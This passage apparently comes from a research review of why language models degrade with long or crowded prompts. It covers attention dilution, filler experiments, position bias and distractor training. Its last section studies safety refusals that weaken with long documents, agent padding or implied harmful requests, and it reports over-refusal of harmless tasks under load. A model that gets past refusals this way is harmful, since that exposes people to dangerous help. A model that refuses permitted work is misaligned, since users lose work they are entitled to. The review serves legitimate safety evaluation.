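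However, Liu's program chose the nouns for the competing sentences at random from a list of 51, so some sentences gave a different code for the river, and the prompt gave no way to tell which code was correct. A careful person would also have to guess. With an average of 50 rival codes at 32,000 tokens, a guess would be right about one time in fifty, so 11 percent is better than chance.

These contradictions account for most of the drop in accuracy. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent when no sentence contradicted the evidence and 25 to 52 percent when at least one did. Sentences that only looked similar, such as a code for the mountain, made very little difference. Every prompt of 4,000 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so it is unclear whether hundreds of sentences that were only similar would have lowered accuracy.

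A contradictory code changes the task, so these losses aren't really capacity-exhaustion failures. The cookies in CogLoadBench, which did lower accuracy, are a fairer test because they never contradict the scones. The contradictions also weaken the finding about attention. A well-functioning head should split its attention between two equally good answers, so low attention on one may only reflect the ambiguity. In prompts without contradictions, attention explained 2 to 10 percent of the variance, though there was also less loss to explain.

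Liu also acknowledges that the main results come from one artificial task and small models, and that the study observed attention without changing it. Gollapudi and colleagues did change it, so their evidence that attention causes failures is stronger, at least for very large collections of documents.

### The dispute over hidden filler

The finding that length is harmless in retrieval conflicts with an earlier experiment. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by putting filler between the facts and the question. They placed the facts at the beginning, since models find material there more easily than in the middle. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with three kinds of filler.

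The first filler was ordinary prose from essays by the investor Paul Graham. Adding about 26,000 tokens of it lowered Mistral's accuracy on school math problems from 70.6 to 35.5 percent. The models could often still find the facts. Llama could recite the relevant text word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was still 24.2 percent lower than without the filler.

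Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still dropped. Commercial models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the math problems and 1 on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in math. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, by far the largest drop among the commercial models.

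Finally, they masked the filler, which hides it from attention completely. Masked tokens get a weight of exactly zero, so they can't dilute the attention on other tokens. They affect only the position numbers, which mark where each token is and continue through the masked stretch. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 19.6 points in math and 21.1 on the multiple-choice questions, and Mistral lost 15.1 and 11.8. On a simple task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, Llama fell from 97 to 47 percent.

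If masking is a fair test of length, these results also count against dilution, because the models failed without any competing tokens. Liu argues that it isn't a fair test. In Liu's own run of the multiple-choice test, masking also lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen models, by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But in the secret-code task, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 96 to 99 percent with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler and only 48 to 54 percent when the same filler was masked. Distance can't explain the gap, because the evidence was equally far from the question in both cases.

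Liu's explanation is that masking makes the position numbers jump by tens of thousands with nothing visible in between, which the model never saw in training. Du and colleagues explain their own result in a partly similar way, linking it to a positional bias that models pick up in training. On either account, the masked test is better evidence about what the models were trained on than about softmax.

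Blank spaces, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, may have a similar problem, since few documents contain thousands of them in a row. Liu tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on the multiple-choice questions, and it scored 59.1 percent with no filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5 percent for visible neutral text, 53.9 percent for masked text and 36.0 percent for visible spaces.

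This doesn't explain why the essays halved Mistral's score, since they were visible, normal English and presumably didn't contradict the math problems. Liu's test of visible filler on multiple-choice questions stops at about 4,000 tokens, so it can't rule out that long stretches of harmless text damage reasoning even when they don't damage retrieval. Liu accepts this possibility. Du and colleagues also found that Mistral recovered to 66.7 percent at 26,000 tokens if it first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem from the copy alone. This recovery is consistent with dilution and with almost any other explanation in which the long prompt causes the failure.

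*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why models can't use their full advertised context, including too little training on distant positions, problems with how models encode position, and "softmax crowding", its term for attention dilution. A combination of causes seems more realistic than a single one.

### A limit on combining two facts

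Dilution does little to explain some of the largest losses in CogLoadBench, which came from shuffling sentences and from replacing a name with "the latter", because neither change adds much text. When a name is replaced, the model has to work out what "the latter" refers to before it can look up the answer, and there is a separate mathematical argument that attention is bad at this kind of two-step lookup.

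Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, call it function composition. One list in the prompt gives each person's mother, such as "the mother of John is Helen". Another gives each person's profession, such as "Helen is a doctor". The question is what John's mother does for a living. They proved that a single attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

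H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs, p is the number of bits in each number and n is the number of people.

In the proof, three people share the work. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier knows that the question is about John. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can easily tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits.

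An attention layer would let Faye send a shorter message. A head's output is one sum divided by another, and Faye can compute her own tokens' part of both sums on her own. Her part is d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator, at p bits each, so she sends H(d + 1)p bits for H heads. If the layer always answered correctly, those bits would have to encode her whole list. When H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, at least two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which of them Faye has.

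For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on about 66,000 bits, so the limit applies once there are around 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17 percent, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

Real models have dozens of layers, so one layer can find John's mother and a later one can find her profession. A model can also write down "John's mother is Helen" before it continues. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that writing out steps helps, though they prove that long chains of lookups need many more written tokens. Their theorem can't explain the failures on CogLoadBench's chain problems, because the models have many layers and the problems involve far fewer than 5,300 substances.

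*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to models with L layers and chains of L functions. For two layers like the one above, the lists in the prompt would need more than 10^48 entries, far more than any actual prompt will ever contain. The result still matters to theorists, and *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) calls it a breakthrough.

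The composition limit isn't specific to attention either. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model, the type of recurrent design that includes Mamba. In both cases, a layer must compress a long prompt into a fixed number of bits before it has computed which part will matter. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism to get around such limits, so they don't apply to every possible design.

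### Time limits that lost their support

Some other well-known results concern how long attention takes to compute. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that the time must grow with the square of the prompt's length, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) used the same hypothesis to argue that faster designs can't solve certain problems, such as finding the two most similar documents in a large collection.

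The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for n variables satisfies a logical formula. It holds that, as the formula's clauses get longer, no method can do much better than trying all 2^n combinations. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false by refuting a weaker hypothesis that it implies. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both labs produced computer-checked proofs.

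The time limits on attention may still hold, but this argument no longer supports them. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis aren't necessarily false. The discovery also hasn't made anything faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination for any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

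The case that attention causes capacity-exhaustion failures barely depends on any of this, because the speed of computing attention does not determine whether the weight falls on the right sentence. The dispersion theorem and Peng and colleagues' limit on a single layer do not rely on the hypothesis.

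## The view that shared training data is the cause

On this view, unrelated model families fail in similar ways because they learn from similar text. In most of that text, the useful context is close by, a problem contains little that its answer doesn't need, and very long inputs are rare. If every developer trains on such text, models from every family get little practice with long or crowded prompts and handle them badly. Changing the training text should then change how a model fails, even when its design stays the same. Dilution, in contrast, follows from the design of attention, whatever text a model has learned from.

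### What models get to practice on

Most documents are short. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a validation set of 1,000 documents, half of which have at most 621 tokens.

Developers also do most training on fairly short windows, the stretches of text a model processes at once. Meta used windows of 8,192 tokens for 15.6 trillion of Llama 3's roughly 16.4 trillion training tokens, according to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026). Such a window often holds several short documents joined end to end, so a model can process thousands of tokens while rarely needing text from more than a few hundred tokens back.

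Even a long document contains few examples of tokens that are far apart. A window of 8,192 tokens contains 8,191 pairs of neighboring tokens but only 192 pairs that are 8,000 tokens apart. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) tests whether this matters by comparing the effective context length, the longest input a model can use, of models trained on windows of about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The model with the longer window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the one with the shorter window needed about a trillion. But the two models progressed alike when measured by how many examples of a given distance their training had included. Both could use 1,280 tokens after about 100 billion examples of that distance, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the size of the window. Mohsin and colleagues report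 that most open models can use well under half of the length they were nominally trained for.

When DeepSeek trained its V3 model, it joined documents together and let attention reach back from each document into the unrelated ones before it. The model therefore had constant practice at ignoring unrelated text, but much less at ignoring text that closely resembles the relevant part, because neighboring documents are rarely about the same thing. That may be one reason similar distractors often do more harm than dissimilar ones, though attention dilution would also produce this pattern.

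*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that longer training windows improved next-token prediction at first and then made it worse, so longer windows alone are not a cure. On all five benchmarks, prediction began to worsen when the training window was roughly 16 to 32 times as long as the average test example.

The choice of long documents matters too. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) extended a small Qwen model's context window to 128,000 tokens, using documents with many words that distant text makes easier to predict. The model did worse when documents were chosen less strictly, even when the training budget was raised from 2 billion to 10 billion tokens. Models may lack text in which distant material matters, which long documents don't necessarily provide.

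Training problems also usually contain few distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) describes a set of math training problems with an average of 0.21 distractors each. This is only one dataset, but part of it comes from NuminaMath, a large public collection.

### The weak middle of long inputs

Many models use information at the start and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, Claude and other models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was higher when that document was near the start or end, and lowest when it was near the middle. This "lost in the middle" effect is a good test of the data view because moving a document doesn't change the question, the answer or the amount of text.

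Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, produced the curve by choosing which tasks to train models on. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from random weights on two tasks that psychologists use to study human memory. Each task begins with a list of 64 random nouns.

- In free recall, the model must repeat the whole list in any order. Every position matters equally, so this is a demand on long-term memory.
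- In running span, the model must repeat only the last few nouns, between one and seven of them. The last noun is part of every answer and the seventh from last is part of about one in seven, so this is a demand on short-term memory.

With free recall alone, the models remembered nearly everything, including the middle of the list. Their preference for the start of the list appeared in the order of their answers, which tended to begin with the first noun and continue in sequence. With running span alone, they recalled the latest nouns best.

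The U appeared when Salvatore and colleagues trained models on both tasks together. The GPT-2 models then recalled the start and end of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but now began its answers from either end of the list. A second experiment, in which models continued a sequence of symbols, gave a similar result. Accuracy was high at every position when the missing symbols could come from anywhere, and also when they came mostly from near the end. Mixing the two produced a U, which was again much weaker in the Llama model.

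The preference for the start of the list also depended on the model's design. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, strongly favored the start in free recall, but T5, an older transformer from Google, had no such preference. T5 can process each item using the items both before and after it, whereas GPT-2 and Llama can use only earlier ones. So the preference seems to need left-to-right processing as well as a task that covers the whole list.

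Salvatore and colleagues also studied attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token even when it carries little meaning. When they disabled attention in layers with strong sinks, free recall got worse, most of all for the first noun, while running span barely changed. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shaped curve disappeared. Attention therefore helps produce the curve, even when the training task determines whether it appears.

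These experiments show that a mixture of demands can create a weak middle. They don't show that ordinary web text contains such a mixture, or that such a mixture explains the weak middle in GPT-3.5. A list of 64 nouns is also very short compared with real prompts.

### The same curve in an untrained network

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shaped curve for a network that has not been trained on any text, which suggests that training data is not the only cause of the weak middle.

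A new network has random weights, so no query matches any key especially well. Each token spreads its attention about evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Causal masking prevents it from attending to later tokens.

Early tokens gain influence because they are already part of the later ones, as an example with three tokens shows. In the first layer, the first token can only copy itself, the second becomes an even blend of the first two, and the third becomes an even blend of all three. In the second layer, the third token takes a third of its new value from each of these results. The first token makes up all of the first result, half of the second and one third of the last, so its share of the new value is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61 percent.

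Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's old value forward and add it to what attention produces. If half of each new value is the old one, the last token keeps much of its own influence, and a U appears:

| Share of the last token's final value (percent) | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Two layers, attention only | 61 | 28 | 11 |
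| Two layers, half carried over each time | 32 | 24 | 44 |

Chowdhury derived the general formula. In a long prompt, let x be a token's position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With H layers of attention and no residual connections, its influence on the final token is

(ln 1/x)^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

This is the same at every position with one layer, but rises steeply toward the start with more layers. Residual connections add a separate spike at the last token.

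The formula closely matched an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured how much a small change to each token would affect the model's final state, and the predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99. The curve was almost the same with and without the model's position encoding, which represents where each token is in the prompt.

Chowdhury then measured a fully trained version of the model. It had learned to respond strongly to the boundaries between documents, but the overall U remained, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury takes this as a sign that standard training doesn't overcome the design. But one would also expect the ratio to grow if the training text rewarded attention to the two ends, so the result isn't clear evidence against the data view.

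*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) traces similar curves in trained models to three parts of the design. Causal masking moves influence toward the start. Residual connections keep it near the end, and so do position encodings that favor recent tokens. The balance between these effects determines each curve's shape.

The test of the theory covered ten models with 3 to 176 billion weights, and up to three text collections per model. Error was measured as the average distance that influence would have to move along the prompt to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the prompt's length. A theory with attention alone had an average error of 0.62, because it put nearly all influence on the first token. Including the strength of the residual connections reduced the error to 0.09. For the five models that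 use ALiBi, an encoding that lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, the prediction did not use the text's content.

These predictions still depend indirectly on training, because Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the strength of the residual connections in trained models. Chowdhury therefore considers their argument partly circular. The two theories are mostly compatible on position encoding, though they seem to disagree. Chowdhury's argument covers rotary encoding, the most common kind today, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. Rotating random numbers leaves them random, so rotary encoding has no effect on average before training, but a model can learn to use it during training.

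### How both accounts can be true

Salvatore and colleagues measured whether a model can recall an item, while the two theories concern influence, or how much a token affects the result. An untrained network has a U-shaped influence curve even though it can't retrieve anything. Chowdhury says that the measure is not retrieval accuracy and that training may overcome the curve. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to failed retrieval for future work.

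The free-recall result is hard to reconcile with a strict architectural limit. Those GPT-2 models had causal masking and residual connections, yet recalled the middle of the list almost perfectly. Their accuracy became U-shaped only when the training task gave extra weight to the end. The mathematical analysis in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) is compatible with this result. In that analysis, masking can favor the start and residual connections can preserve a preference for the end, but neither alone forces a U shape.

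*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports the clearest experiment on both causes at once. The researchers trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight and give its label. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favored the start, deeper ones more strongly, and showed no U-shaped bias toward both ends. When the matching item was always first or last in training, networks with position encodings developed that U-shaped bias. A network with causal masking but no position encoding learned to favor the first position but not the last.

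So design alone produced a preference for the start, and the data determined whether there was also one for the end. However, these networks contained little besides attention. Chowdhury attributes the rise at the end to residual connections, so this experiment may underestimate what the full design does by itself.

Most plausibly, the design gives a new model a preference for the start and end of its input, and training determines how much of that preference remains in the model's answers. Some trained models favor the start and others the end, according to the research review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), and the bias can become marginal in practical document search, where distractors also occupy the favored positions.

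The effect is also now small in ordinary use. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the document containing the answer at five different positions among twenty documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. A model's design is the same in every language, so this difference must come from training or from the text, for example if Arabic takes more tokens. GPT-5.2's gap in Arabic was only 1.2 points, so not every model has a larger gap in Arabic. Twenty documents are far fewer than the thousands that overwhelm attention in retrieval tests.

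### Training on distractors

If models fail under load because they were trained on too few examples of it, training them on more should help. Shi and colleagues used GSM-IC, their 2023 set of math problems with irrelevant sentences, only to test models, but Yang and colleagues used their 2025 benchmark, GSM-DC, to train models as well as test them.

A GSM-DC problem might describe how many supermarkets of various chains several campuses have and ask for one of the numbers. A program first builds the sequence of calculations that leads to the answer. It then adds distractors, which are quantities outside that sequence and so can't change the answer. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion weights on 30,000 problems and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. The table shows results for new problems with up to 15 steps, the same range as in training.

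| Distractors in training | Accuracy without distractors (percent) | Accuracy with distractors (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 |

Adding distractors lowered the score of the model trained on clean problems by 46 points, but lowered the score of the model with the hardest training by only about 4. The hardest training removed nearly all of the loss without lowering scores on clean problems.

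Yang and colleagues also report gains outside the training range, on problems with 16 to 22 steps, where accuracy with distractors was 18.6 percent after the hardest training and 13.2 percent after clean training. But the distractors still came from the same program and sentence templates. The model may have learned to recognize what irrelevant sentences look like in GSM-DC, which wouldn't help with a contract or a scientific paper.

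In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) made a harder test of transfer by taking their training distractors from different sources than their test distractors. They covered eleven benchmarks, including document search, science questions and tool use. The results depended heavily on the training method. When the distractors resembled the question, Qwen3 4B averaged 24.6. Training it to imitate worked answers lowered the average to 16.7, apparently because the model forgot other skills. Rewarding correct answers raised the average to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for identifying the helpful material in the prompt raised it to 33.4.

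With unrelated chat in the prompt, the same four scores were 34.8, 21.7, 39.2 and 40.8. Rewarding only correct answers slightly lowered the unrelated-chat score of a second model, a small Llama distilled from DeepSeek's R1, from 23.0 to 21.6. All these scores are for prompts with distractors, so some of the gains may come from better general reasoning rather than resistance to distractors.

*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction easier to draw. It uses self-play, in which the same model writes misleading hints for a math problem and then tries to solve the problem despite them. The hints change as the model improves, so it can't memorize a fixed set. Zhang and colleagues then measured how many points the trained model lost when they added other kinds of distractors.

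Training made Qwen3 4B more robust to some new distractors, but not all of them. The loss fell from 9.4 to 4.9 points on a set of general knowledge questions and from 19.0 to 16.2 on elementary science questions. On math problems with irrelevant sentences, the loss barely changed, from 3.0 to 3.1 points. That is odd, since the training was in math, but there was also little loss to remove.

Hints from this small Qwen model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points, so whatever it learned to exploit was not specific to Qwen. But these hints are half-true steps toward a wrong solution, and they might mislead a careful person too.

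None of this proves that missing practice caused the weakness, because training can also teach a model to compensate for a flaw in its design. Models can also improve without extra distractors in their training. The model in *DAGGER* became more robust after learning to write out each problem as a graph of quantities, including the irrelevant ones, even though its training problems contained very few distractors. The training results do show that a large part of the loss isn't an unavoidable result of the design, because the loss shrank while the design stayed the same.

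### How much text developers share

If each developer's training data consists mostly of short documents and clean problems, the data view can explain why every model family gets worse on average, even if no two developers share a page. Shared pages matter more for explaining why different models fail on the same items, since two models that learned from the same misleading page could make the same mistake.

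There is decent evidence that collections for open models have this general shape. Llama 3's short windows are one example, and Olmo 3's separate training stage for long inputs is another. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, about two-thirds of the text in that stage was the ordinary mix of short documents. The pool of long documents was almost entirely scientific PDFs, with no separate category for books or transcripts.

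There is less evidence that the models learned from the same pages. Overlap varies widely even between public datasets, and the makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini keep theirs secret. We can reasonably infer, but not confirm, that these models learned from many of the same pages. The same is true of the assumption that their training problems contained few distractors, since these companies could have trained on prompts with many distractors for years without saying so.

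Teacher models are another possible link between model families. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* used Llama 3.1 8B to write synthetic training text and limited each rephrased document to 1,024 tokens. Text like this could pass on a teacher's habits and add to the surplus of short documents. It doesn't have to add to that surplus, because it can be combined into longer documents. When the paper did this, the resulting models' predictions improved on both short and long texts.

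Olmo 3 was trained partly on answers from Qwen models, which shows that a teacher model can influence a student built by a different developer. It is unclear whether this influence includes weakness under load. The student could learn the weakness from the teacher's answers, or develop it independently from the same kind of web text and the same design. Comparing the two finished models can't show which happened.

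## The view that shared safety tuning is the cause

Safety tuning can explain only why refusals weaken under load, not why models get sums wrong or miss documents. The small models that Salvatore and colleagues trained on lists of nouns had no safety tuning, and they were still worse at recalling items from the middle of a list.

For refusals, the argument is that developers teach refusal with similar methods and partly the same public data. Most of the examples are short and state the harmful request openly, and training on them mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Refusal then becomes unreliable in long or crowded prompts in every model family, because no developer trained for those conditions. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and some are better supported than others.

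### How similar the training is

Safety-tuning methods are similar in outline. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach as a mixture of instruction tuning and preference training. Exceptions include reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI trains to reason about safety guidelines before answering, a method called deliberative alignment.

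The case for shared data is weaker. Some open models, such as Olmo 3, reuse the same safety datasets. But *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving safety, so two developers could easily pick different ones.

Public safety prompts are short. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) measured samples from two datasets and found that harmful requests in HarmBench, a test set, averaged 18 tokens. The disguised requests in WildJailbreak, which developers also use for training, averaged 142 tokens, and the longest had 614. Extending a model's context window doesn't necessarily add safety training on longer prompts. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) gives a recipe for windows of up to four million tokens and acknowledges that it does not address safety alignment.

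It is less clear whether the training data is mostly explicit. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that HarmBench and another test set, AdvBench, are full of near-duplicates and openly alarming words. But these sets are for testing, so they are better evidence of what developers check than of what they train on. WildJailbreak contains 82,728 disguised harmful requests, so at least some training data goes beyond the obvious cases.

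### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues compared the safety-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They took harmful replies and measured, at each position, how much the two versions disagreed about the next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the tuned model and the base model, respectively, give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two models agree completely. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so tuning had mostly changed how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

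Changing how a reply begins can greatly reduce harmful answers. On 330 harmful requests, the tuned Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base model normally gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of these requests, but to only 2 to 16 percent when its reply started with a refusal phrase. It had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing seldom go on to help.

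Training also does little to teach a model more than this. Human writers rarely write examples that begin to help and then refuse. Preference training with reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself writes. Once nearly all of those replies begin with a refusal, they hardly ever contain harmful text later on for the training to penalize.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces shallow alignment to ordinary next-token training, because the training signal concentrates on early tokens and fades for later ones. Two developers could therefore end up with the same weakness even if their training examples were entirely different.

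Shallow safety tuning could also be avoided. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models with a staged curriculum and measured how strongly the training suppressed unsafe tokens. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard preference training. Between positions 20 and 100 of the reply, it rose from an average of 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, but it cites work from 2024 for this, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

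A model may also detect a problem without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal state became clearer as a harmful reply went on, even though the model kept writing it.

The argument is weakest in moving from short refusals to long prompts. Qi and colleagues studied shallowness, which concerns the position of a word in the reply, but they did not vary load, the material in the prompt. A crowded prompt could plausibly upset a decision the model makes in its first few words. But a model with deeper safety training could also fail if it never picked out the harmful request from everything around it.

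### The same requests with a long document

Long inputs do lower safety scores in many families. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 1,543 risky instructions, first alone and then with a related document averaging about 5,400 words. All 16 scored lower with the document. The share of safe replies fell from 89.9 to 77.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 73.7 to 40.4 percent for GPT-4o, and from 74.2 to 13.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

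The scoring exaggerates these drops. Lu and colleagues ran each long test twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted a case as safe only if both replies were safe. A model that is safe 74.2 percent of the time would pass two independent tests only 55 percent of the time, even if the document had no effect. This scoring could account for all of the 24.6 points that Mixtral 8x7B lost, three-quarters of Claude's drop, and up to about a third of Llama's.

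The documents covered the same risky subject as the instructions, so their subject as well as their length could have affected safety. To separate these effects, Lu and colleagues compared related documents with unrelated documents and random words of the same length, using two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models. All four models were least safe with related documents, though for the Llama models the differences between the three kinds of text were fairly small.

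The Llama models became steadily less safe as the documents got longer, while the GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little, up to more than 8,000 words. Llama seems to respond mostly to length and GPT-4o mostly to subject matter, though the average result looks like one common weakness. If both families had learned the same fragile habit from the same kind of training, they would probably respond more alike.

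### Agents that refuse more and agents that refuse less

The differences are larger in a test of agents. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks to carry out with simulated tools. They padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. The table shows the results for random padding.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
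|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5 to nearly 40 percent | Fell from 80 to 40 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80 percent to 10 or 40 percent | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high, up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

The paper gives two inconsistent figures for Grok's refusal rate. The abstract gives about 10 percent with 200,000 tokens of padding, while the results section gives half the original 80 percent. The rate fell substantially in either case.

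If shared safety tuning made refusals weaken under load, refusal rates should all fall, or at least not rise. But the rates for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok moved in opposite directions, and GPT-5's hardly changed. Supporters of the view could reply that short training examples leave a model's behavior in long contexts undefined, so its refusal rate might rise or fall. That is reasonable, but it makes the view much less informative, because it would then explain only why refusals become unreliable, not why they weaken.

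Another possibility is that overload makes the decision to refuse partly random. A model with a starting refusal rate near 5 percent would refuse more often, and one near 80 percent less often. If Grok's correct figure is 40 percent, the two models ended up at almost the same rate. If it is 10 percent, this explanation doesn't work, because Grok's rate fell well past the middle.

The refusal rate is also a poor measure of danger here. Grok refused fewer harmful tasks, but it had largely lost the ability to carry out any task, harmful or not. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to a third, and its score on harmless tasks halved, so its extra refusals can't fully explain the decline. It refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, but performed even worse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.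 They also accessed three of the models through an intermediary service, and the providers' filters may have affected the results.

### Refusals that come from confusion

A model can refuse a request because the request is harmful or because the model doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for a mechanism common to both. They built 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In each group, one prompt calls for a safety refusal, such as a request for a private person's details. Another calls for a knowledge refusal, such as the same request about someone who doesn't exist. The model should answer the other two.

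Son and colleagues recorded the internal state of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models at the end of each prompt. For each of two types of refusal, they subtracted the state for an answerable prompt from the state for its matching refusal prompt, then averaged the differences over all groups to get a refusal direction. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The two types became clearly distinct only in the last few layers.

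The overlap was lopsided. A simple classifier trained on safety refusals also recognized knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

So a model that has lost track of a long prompt could plausibly refuse through much of the same internal process as one that recognizes harm, and a test that only counts refusals would score both as safe behavior. This may have happened to GPT-4.1-nano. But Son and colleagues studied short prompts and small open models, so nobody has yet shown this process in models overloaded by long prompts. They also compared only instruction-tuned models, which leaves open whether safety tuning created the shared direction or only strengthened something from pretraining.

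Extra text can also make models refuse harmless questions for a different reason, which is that some of the text is harmful. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found this in systems that add retrieved documents to a user's question. The size of the effect depended on each model's own safety training, which is again hard to reconcile with the view that the models share the same training.

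### Stated and implied requests

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* and found that how explicit the request is matters much more than how long the prompt is. They compared harmful requests stated outright with three versions of implied requests, each of which takes a different kind of reasoning to understand. The table shows the average percentage of safe replies.

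| Added context | Stated request | Implied request, range of the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52–60 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 40–46 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 40–45 |

The first column is evidence against the idea that short training examples produce refusals that only work in short prompts. A request of about a dozen words remained recognizable in 64,000 tokens of other text, although the safety data we know about contains nothing nearly that long. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55 percent, but most of the other models stayed above 90.

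The other column supports the view's claim about explicit examples. With no added context, models already gave unsafe replies to over 40 percent of the implied requests on average. Fu and colleagues found that the models could usually work out harmless requests of the same form, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the unsafe replies. Refusal seems to depend partly on the harmful request being stated explicitly, as one would expect from training on explicit requests. More reasoning before the answer improved refusals but did not eliminate the problem.

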